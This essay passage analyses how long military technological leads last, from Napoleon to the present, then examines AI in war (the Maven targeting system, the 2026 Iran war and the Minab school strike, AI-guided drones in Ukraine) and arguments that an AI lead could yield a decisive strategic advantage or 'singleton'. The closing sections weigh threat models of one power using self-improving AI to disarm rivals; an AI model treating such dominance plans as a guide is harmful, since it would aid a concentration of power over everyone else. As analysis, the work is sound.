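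The leads in the table do not get steadily shorter. Among the great powers of the last two centuries, they lasted about ten years for Napoleon, twenty for Prussia, four for Germany and 25 for the United States. Krepinevich warned in 1994, near the start of the American lead, that a serious competitor might soon appear. China took about two decades to become one. CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, counted more than twenty years of decisive American superiority over regional opponents. The historian Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of Krepinevich's later book, argues instead that rivals began to catch up almost at once and that the lead is now "slender at best". Both accounts can be right, because rivals may start catching up early and still take a generation to do it.

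Krepinevich argued that major powers get a new technology fairly quickly if they can afford it and understand how to use it. Russia and China were too poor or too far behind in the 1990s, so the American lead does not contradict him. But the condition weakens his claim, because it means leads are short only when rivals are rich and competent.

He also asked whether "fairly quickly" is quick enough, and the answer depends on how long a war takes. Germany needed six weeks to defeat France in 1940, and its lead lasted about thirty times as long. A lead of a few years is long enough to beat a neighbour but much less useful against a series of enemies, because the later ones have time to watch and learn.

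### What makes an innovation hard to copy

Horowitz used case histories and statistics to test his two conditions for copying, money and organisational capacity, on four innovations: the battle fleets of the dreadnought era, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. According to the contents list posted by Andrew Erickson (2011), the statistics include a survival model of nuclear diffusion, which estimates how likely a country without the bomb is to get it in a given period.

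Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise. After 1945 most navies stopped competing, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and missiles that could sink carriers. The Soviet navy tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Nuclear weapons are expensive too, but an existing armed force can absorb them fairly easily. They widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else until falling costs let poorer states acquire them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it kills a group's own members and disrupts how the group operates. Older groups that had succeeded with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it.

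Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that how long a lead lasts also depends on whether civilians want the technology. Railway companies laid track to carry goods, so every European army soon had a network to use. Stealth aircraft have no commercial customers, and their technology has spread slowly.

The theory fits guided weapons well, since the missiles spread decades before the costly network for finding distant targets. It fits steppe cavalry badly, because Persia and China were held back by a lack of grass. It is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz concedes, when discussing military culture, that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

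*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by the security researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. It compares Germany's effort to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany launched its first equivalent of HMS *Dreadnought* two years after the original. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft, the F-117. Foreign investment, enormous trade and an extensive espionage programme should have made copying easy for China.

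In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), the brothers explain that much of the knowledge behind a modern weapon is tacit. Thousands of engineers and workers have learned it by experience, and nobody has written it all down. A stolen blueprint may not show how to cast a turbine blade without impurities, and even a perfect part can corrode because it interacts electrically with the part beside it. China had worked on this type of fighter engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet by Mauro Gilli's account its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests in 2019. The brothers' reply to critics in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine.

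Two cases are not many for a trend covering more than a century, and a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in more than complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments impose export controls because technical difficulty alone does not stop weapons from spreading. It adds that the brothers say little about the arms trade, through which Ethiopia got the rifles it used at Adwa.

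Gady raised a more serious problem. An American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion and a long-range anti-ship missile at most a little over $1 million, so the price of one ship would buy roughly 13,000 missiles. Mauro Gilli replied that the United States could also force rivals to spend heavily, as when its B-1 bomber pushed the Soviet Union into building very expensive air defences. He also doubted that China would be building its own carriers if it thought missiles were enough. His answer about carriers is reasonable, but he was wrong to say in the same interview that basic countermeasures greatly limited the use of drones in war. Drones now cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine.

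A rival can end a military lead either by copying an innovation or by neutralising it, so the Gillis and Krepinevich disagree less than they seem to. China took more than thirty years to copy a stealth fighter, while Russian jamming defeated the Excalibur shell in weeks. Greater complexity has made the most advanced weapons slower to copy, but it protects them much less against cheap countermeasures.

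### Ten thousand years of weapons

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used far more data in *Rise of the war machines* than anyone else discussed here. They used Seshat, a databank of world history, to study 373 societies that had occupied 35 areas, each about 100 kilometres across, over almost 10,000 years up to the Industrial Revolution. For every century, they gave each society a score based on which of 46 military technologies it had, including metals, projectiles, armour, animals and fortifications.

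A simple model of invention is dT/dt = kNT, where T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. The speed at which technology improves, dT/dt, rises with population because more people means more potential inventors, and with the level of technology because inventors build on what already exists.

To test this and other ideas, they predicted each area's score from conditions a century earlier. Putting the supposed cause before the effect makes a causal reading more plausible, although they say it cannot prove one. Apart from an area's own earlier score, the strongest predictor was having both iron and cavalry. Its standardised effect was 0.047, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in this measure goes with a rise of 0.047 standard deviations in the score a century later. World population came next (0.039), followed by having a language related to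 those of well-armed societies (0.037) and being close to the hubs of the Silk Roads (0.027). Farm yields had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some checks.

The size of a state's population and territory and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. The Arabian Peninsula had no large states in the early first millennium CE, yet around 300 it adopted much of the military equipment in use elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade tied it more closely to Persia and Rome. The highest score moved repeatedly from one area to another, and latecomers tended to catch up with the leaders.

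This is good evidence that no early empire could keep weapons to itself just by being large. We can learn little from it about how long leads last, because most of the leads in the table were shorter than the century between measurements. World population is also the same for every region in a given century, so it may help explain why weapons improved everywhere but not why one region was ahead. Finally, the score records what a society had, not how well it fought, so France and Germany would have scored much alike in 1940.

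### Five conditions for lasting dominance

An advantage lasts longer when rivals cannot make the innovation or keep it supplied. Settled states learned to ride and shoot like nomads but could not feed enough horses to match them. France soon lost its lead in ironclad warships because Britain launched a better one thirteen months after the French ship. Prussia's advantage in railways fits this pattern less well, because Austria and France also had trains and lacked only the staff to run them.

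A countermeasure can end a lead that copying alone has not. In 1813, the allies ended Napoleon's lead by refusing battle when he commanded in person. Walls could stop horsemen, and settled peoples had built them long before anyone fought on horseback, yet the steppe's lead lasted more than two thousand years. Farmers had to leave the walls to work their fields, and the Mongols used conquered peoples to break into the cities. To end a lead, a countermeasure has to protect most of what the attacker wants, and the defender has to be able to sustain it.

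The leader's economy also has to support the effort, as Germany's could not once its short campaigns became a long war. Krepinevich gives the example of Japan, which built a first-rate carrier force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's and could not keep up once the United States responded. European conquest overseas also fits this pattern. According to figures in CNAS (2021), Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China six and India less than two. The Mongols are an exception. They were a small herding people who conquered some of the richest states in the world because each conquest supplied engineers, ships and soldiers for the next, though an army supplied this way has to keep winning.

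A leading power's aims can unite its enemies. Napoleon's demands kept driving Austria back to war, while Bismarck's restraint toward Austria in 1866 helped keep it neutral in 1870. The United States does not fit this pattern, since no great-power alliance formed against it after 1991, even though it was further ahead of its rivals than any earlier power had been.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) offers an explanation based on alliances over the last five centuries. It found that states often combined against the strongest power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The more dominant the sea power was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. Sea powers did take India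 and much of Africa, but these were not great powers and had little chance of forming such a coalition.

The last condition, which concerns gains more than leads, is that a winner has to turn its advantage into something hard to undo before the advantage disappears. Prussia joined the German states into one country, which survived long after every rival had a general staff of its own. British settlers and their descendants became the majority in Australia. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars as a people, and China still governs their homeland. Time alone is not enough, however. The United States spent twenty years in Afghanistan without making its gains hard to undo.

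Whether rivals could make and supply the innovation best explains how long the leads in the table lasted. The longest leads were over peoples who could not, and the shortest were between industrial or neighbouring states that could. The American lead falls in between because its most capable rivals were temporarily poor.

### What so few cases can show

Eight cases are very few for testing five conditions. Even if each condition were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the cases could cover at most eight of them. The cases are also not independent. The Prussian staff grew out of defeat by Napoleon, and American planners took the idea of a reconnaissance-strike network from Soviet officers. Some of the gains, such as Kuwait's independence, have not ended, so nobody can yet say how long they will last.

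Colonial conquest shows that military leads are not always short, so Krepinevich's rule of short leads can hold only among powers of similar strength. Even then the rule is partly circular, because a country that loses a contest may no longer count as a major power. By 1900, for example, India and China were no longer considered great powers, so their subordination would not have counted against the rule.

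It is also uncertain how much better ways of fighting contributed to the earliest European conquests. *Myths of military revolution*, by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, argues that the defining features of Europe's military revolution at home were absent from its early expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. If so, the Portuguese and Spanish conquests in the table owed more to local allies, disease and politics than the "source of speed" column suggests. The nineteenth-century conquests are more reliable evidence of a technological lead.

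The most important omission may be ancient China. For centuries it was divided among competing states that copied one another's armies and formed alliances against the strongest, much as European states later did. No European state ever conquered all the others, but the Chinese state of Qin defeated the last of its six main rivals in 221 BCE, after their alliances against it had repeatedly broken down. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, but the six states did not permanently recover their independence, and the Han dynasty soon ruled a united empire that lasted, with one interruption, for four centuries.

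## Artificial intelligence in war, 2022 to 2026

Railways and tanks let armies move faster, whereas artificial intelligence has so far mostly sped up the work before an attack, such as finding targets, choosing weapons and passing on orders. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and in the first 24 hours American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a software platform. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that was ten times what had been possible before Maven. The war was still going on in early December. In Ukraine, both armies use AI to help cheap drones reach their targets despite jamming.

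### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. In 2022 an executive of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the firm's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts spent 97 per cent of their time fetching data from many systems that could not exchange it.

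Maven puts data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, another program ranks aircraft and weapons for the attack by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the same feeds to judge the damage.

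Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated targeting software in March 2026. He narrowed a list of possible targets to one car in a parking lot, and the software proposed a machine gun on an armoured vehicle as the best weapon. He summarised the procedure as "Left click, right click, left click," according to a press report on the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

A campaign against a whole country involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out six stages, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

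1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit, such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer explains the likely consequences of each strike.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write orders for the units.

Maven shortens several of these stages. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target, but that person may not have time to examine a target before approving it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a hundred people dividing the work would have six minutes for each target. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that the software can also connect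 the sensor to the weapon by itself once an operator approves a target.

The best evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. The gain was in staff rather than speed, and no enemy was trying to jam or deceive the team.

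Since then Palantir has added Claude, Anthropic's language model, so that users can question the data in ordinary English. An official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that does not itself recommend targets. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and turned to its competitors.

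### Thirteen thousand targets and a $35,000 drone

According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, including more than 2,000 command posts and communications sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. After the first day, the average was about 325 targets a day, a third of the first day's total.

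AI also protected American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a US Air Force officer, cites the head of the air force's special operations command as saying that warnings of Iranian threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now take two or three seconds. Warning time is a better measure of useful speed than a count of targets, because a pilot can act on a warning only if it arrives in time.

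Iran could not match this, and it fought back with missiles and large numbers of cheap drones. Its missiles destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, one of only 16 in the US fleet, and hit five refuelling aircraft. Scharre reported in June that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states had shot down 1,700 Iranian missiles and drones. An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some estimates, while a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million. Firing one Patriot at a Shahed therefore costs between 110 and 570 times as much as the drone.

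That ratio overstates Iran's advantage, since a Patriot that saves a $300 million aircraft is worth its price. Supply is the more serious problem. By June the United States had fired about half its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, a longer-range defence system, and replacing them will take years. The United States has cheaper interceptors, including one that costs about $15,000, but needs far more of them.

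### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and other counts range from 150 to 175.

The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but the American target database still listed it as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a program that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the site several times after that without correcting the entry.

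How much AI was to blame is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a reviewer working from the old information, without comparing old and new satellite pictures, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

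Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Its sources, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports.

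These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong entry was a human mistake made years before the war, and such mistakes can kill without AI, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But a planner with a shorter list might have had time to order a new comparison of the pictures. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that when AI copies what armed forces already do, it can speed up their errors too. Earlier experience does not suggest that the technology corrects such errors by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied its first use in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

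### Whether faster strikes brought a faster result

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. The political result is much less clear. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son now leads the country. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but Iran fired on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and weeks of American bombing followed. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026) describes a lull at the end of July.

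Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). President Trump's party lost the midterm elections the next day, partly because of the war. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that Trump then said renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the negotiations. By early December the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes continuing strikes by both sides, an American naval blockade and repeated attacks on tankers. An American F-16 went down over the strait on 4 December because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

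*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that Cooper had told the Pentagon by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. By then the Americans could strike targets faster than they could find new ones worth striking. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. It is impossible to know how the war would have gone without Maven, and some of its aims may have been impossible to achieve from the air. Ground troops took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but the war on Iran was fought with aircraft and missiles, which could kill a government's leader but not replace the government.

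### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Some Ukrainian drones use AI for terminal guidance, which lets them finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's video link. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has supplied thousands of modules that do this, according to the technology site Live in the Future.

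Russia responded quickly. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets by itself, using a computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. Russia also began using fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine was making its own within about a year.

New forms of organisation spread almost as quickly. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate military branch in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Drone designs have also spread between countries. Iran supplied Russia with thousands of attack drones, and Russia has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs.

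Each of these leads lasted only between several months and two years, mainly because the parts come from civilian industry. Both armies can buy cameras, motors and small computers made for hobbyists and factories, and can examine the drones that crash on their side of the front. Terminal guidance has helped drones get through, but neither side has had it alone for long enough to break the other's line.

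### Four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and five colleagues at RAND asked how AI would change war if human brainpower were no longer scarce. They divided fighting into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

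Their argument about quantity rests on a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose two forces have A and B units left, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate of a on the first side and b on the second. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it, so dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The first side therefore wins if aA² is larger than bB², and the second wins if it is smaller, so a side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

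Strength grows with the square of a force's size because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. If 300 drones are each four times as good as the enemy's, their strength is 4 × 300², or 360,000, the same as that of 600 enemy drones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the RAND study, gives a more extreme example, in which 300 jets of ninefold quality lose to 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 810,000 and the drones' is 902,500, so by the formula about 300 drones survive.

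The result holds only if every unit can fire at any enemy. If the fight breaks up into duels, as it might when only a few drones can reach the enemy at a time, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. A force's strength is then proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, which gives very different answers.

| Quality of the 300 | Ordinary units needed to match them, square law | Ordinary units needed, linear law |
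|---|---|---|
| Equal | 300 | 300 |
| 4 times | 600 | 1,200 |
| 9 times | 900 | 2,700 |
| 25 times | 1,500 | 7,500 |

The RAND team took the ninefold figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 propeller fighter. They thought it was probably near the limit of what one side could achieve against a capable enemy. The advantage can be larger against a weak one. By the square law, the nine American tanks that beat 28 Iraqi tanks at 73 Easting would have needed almost a tenfold advantage just to make the fight even.

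AI matters here because it removes the pilot. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat or life support, and it can be stored for years like a missile. The team estimated that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy about 1,400 robots. Under the square law, 900 would be enough to match a ninefold advantage, but under the linear law even 1,400 would lose. The case for using many cheap drones is strong where they can attack at once, such as against a warship or an air base, and weaker where range or jamming keeps most of them out of the fight.

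The second contest, hiding against finding, may also go against the side with the better sensors. The RAND team described "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, produce false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. They also pointed out that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, though a good approximate answer is often enough in practice. They argued more persuasively that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse information it does not have. Events in 2026 partly support them. Iran was still launching drones and missiles in December, long after the Americans had struck most of the targets they could list. At the front in Ukraine, however, finding is still ahead of hiding.

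The RAND researchers expected AI to change command less. Even if headquarters had very capable computers, it and the units at the front would each know things the other did not. The researchers therefore expected armies to keep mission command, which gives officers the kind of freedom that German officers had at Sedan. Jamming strengthens their case, since a unit that depends on orders from the rear is helpless when it loses contact.

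In cyber warfare the attacker has had the advantage, because attackers need only one flaw in millions of lines of code. The RAND team thought that AI could help defenders more than attackers by removing flaws before anyone installs the software, although the AI tools would also become targets. Scharre reports that Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model to give defenders a head start, letting several technology companies use it first to find and repair weaknesses. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated in April that cyber abilities like those of the best models would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

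The study advised the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Maven, by contrast, mainly helps a highly centralised force find targets for expensive weapons.

### Who expects to gain

American officials call their aim "decision advantage" or "decision dominance", meaning that commanders understand the situation and act before the enemy can respond. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) calls the goal "analytic superiority". In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave Maven a permanent place in the budget to keep this advantage. More than 100,000 people in the Defense Department now use it, up from about 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called the Iran campaign the first large combat operation really driven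 by AI, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

History partly supports the idea. Slow orders did the French serious harm at Sedan, but the German advantage ended once the Red Army had learned to counter it, and Grossman and Goldman concede that AI is already spreading widely.

Scharre argues that the United States will not get an advantage in drones and AI like the one it had in stealth and guided weapons. Drones need no special technology, and Chinese language models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train theirs on the output of American models. He expects the advantage to go to whoever adopts the tools best, and the American record on adoption is mixed. A US programme that began in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems produced only hundreds. Scharre thinks that export controls on chips and action against the copying of models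 could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. That would be shorter than Germany's lead in armoured warfare, but he thinks the armed forces could use the time to learn.

CSET was more doubtful in an analysis written before the Iran war, judging that AI was unlikely to transform warfare in the near term because neither the United States nor China had changed its operations or organisation to suit the technology. The war has made this judgement partly out of date. Targeting staffs are now much smaller, and the systems that CSET described as immature have been used to run a large campaign. But the plan, to bomb a long list of targets until the enemy gave way, would have been familiar in 1991. Ukraine comes closer to the complete change that CSET had in mind, with its drone branch and a front that drones dominate.

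China's armed forces call their goal "intelligentized" warfare. In January 2026 state television showed a swarm of 200 drones. Researchers in the Chinese military also hope to build a "command brain" that would help direct whole battles, which Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes as a distant prospect. The Chinese military has not fought a major war for decades, so it lacks the combat data to train such a system and hopes that simulations can supply some of it. Its researchers also worry about bias, unreliable software and a shortage of skilled people. Nouwens adds that if corruption among senior officers continues, China's leaders may want machines in command because they do not trust their generals, a motive that has little to do with speed. Foreign governments would then find it harder to tell how China reached its decisions, which would make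 escalation more likely in a crisis.

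## The argument that a lead in AI would be decisive

Faster targeting and cheap drones have so far given no country more than a brief advantage over a capable rival. People who expect AI to make one power dominant are mostly thinking of its use in research, above all research on AI itself. They start from Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which he thought could produce a "singleton". In the definition that Amadori and colleagues quote, this is a world with one highest decision-making body, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

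The argument has four steps. AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI. Progress then no longer depends on how many good researchers a country has, so it accelerates, and a rival a few months behind has far more ground to make up. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons and finds a cheap way to disarm other states. It then uses or threatens to use that power to stop every other AI programme, so nobody can catch up.

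Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). If progress became fast enough, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors would improve missile defence and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting limits on the technology.

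*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that threat too. The paper compares sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. But Cortés depended on local allies, so the comparison suggests that even a state with a large technological lead may need local help to subdue others.

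### What six months would be worth

A short lead in calendar time amounts to a longer lead in years of normal progress when technology advances faster than normal. If the leader is *t* calendar years ahead and technology is advancing *s* times as fast as normal, the lead in normal years is *L* = *t* × *s*. For example, if a year of research brings ten years' worth of normal progress, a rival who is six months behind is five normal years behind. The table uses that six-month lead and Scharre's two figures for the American lead, three months now and perhaps 18 with stricter controls.

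| Calendar lead | At 10 times normal speed | At 100 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | 150 years |

Five years is slightly longer than Germany's lead in armoured warfare and half as long as Napoleon's lead. Fifty years is twice the American lead in guided weapons. But the historical leads lasted for years of calendar time, during which the leader could build weapons, train men and fight. If a six-month lead put a power fifty normal years ahead, it would still have only six months to act before its rivals reached its present level. In 1990 the United States needed more than five months just to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia.

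The size of the lead needed is also uncertain. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, and concluded that since the Industrial Revolution a thirty-year lead has probably been enough to conquer the world. If progress ran ten times faster than normal, the equivalent lead would be three calendar years, and at a hundred times faster it would be about four months. He wrote that a six-month lead would be worth 15 to 150 years, but his own range of speeds gives 5 to 50. Six months would be worth thirty years only if progress ran sixty times faster than normal.

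Kokotajlo's thirty-year figure is a guess about a hypothetical war. A Germany moved back to 1910 would also have lost its foreign suppliers of oil and ore. The Taliban fought mostly with weapons of old Soviet design, and the United States was far more than thirty years ahead of them in most air force technology, yet it lost. The estimate may be reasonable for destroying an opposing army, but it is less convincing for controlling a country afterwards.

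### A leader that keeps its ideas secret

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay uses a simple model of gradual progress to argue that one project could pull ahead of everyone else, answering the common objection that the rest of the world together will always produce more ideas. In the model, each project can use every published idea plus any it has kept secret, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader therefore does not have to discover more than everyone else combined. It can build on what the others publish while keeping its own secrets, and its store of secrets grows faster than theirs.

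The model works only if the project can keep its secrets and afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo thought both were possible for a few years. AI companies already ran for years on investors' money. He expected research to speed up much more than spying, which still depends on people working their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one project. He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a gradual but very fast transition would give someone a decisive advantage.

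Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument that his critics had missed. His 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if every project keeps everything secret, the calendar lead stays fixed, and multiplying it by the speed-up is correct.

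Most progress is unlikely to be secret, however, so the leader's lead in calendar time would probably shrink. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain ten a year. They are three years behind. If published research speeds up so that the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, while the leader's secret ideas increase only to 40, the rivals are less than five months behind. At the original pace, the leader would be four years ahead, not the 30 years found by multiplying its original lead by ten. Multiplying today's gap by a future speed-up therefore overstates the leader's advantage, unless the leader does most of the speeding up itself.

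Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and probably more likely than in the past. He judged that a company would probably gain one if it did about 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of a very fast industrial revolution Kokotajlo had borrowed, doubted that a company could gain such an advantage but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily.

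An early lead might also compound through wealth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a leader and a follower that improve their AI, use it across their economies and build computing infrastructure. Better AI speeds up AI research. The leader also spends its extra income on more computers, which earn it more income, so the gap can widen even if the technology spreads. The simulations covered 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 per cent of the runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment could adjust, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and was still pulling away.

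Those percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the choice of assumptions. The gap is also enormous. For comparison, Europe's manufacturing output in 1900 was a little over thirty times India's. Faster AI research played a part in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the threshold, while only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached it through accumulated wealth alone. The median time was about ten years with self-improving AI, though some runs took only three, and 14.5 years through accumulation. These are long periods for a follower not to respond. The model has no third countries or alliances, and it measures income, not military power.

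### How much of the work speeds up

The argument depends on research going many times faster. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under one per cent in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company also compared how Claude and human researchers chose what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

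Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how far such figures are from a tenfold speed-up. If a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up needs AI to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, and a hundredfold speed-up at least 99 per cent. The calculation is only a rough guide, because leading a piece of research is not the same as doing it instantly. The share also rose from under one per cent to 26 in six months, so it could reach 90 before long.

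Even then, something else would limit the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which AI improves itself and only the supply of computing power limits progress. Weapons have more limits than software does. A ten-year programme might spend four years on research and design, four on construction and testing, and two on training units to use the weapon. If AI made the research and design a hundred times faster and changed nothing else, the programme would still take about six years.

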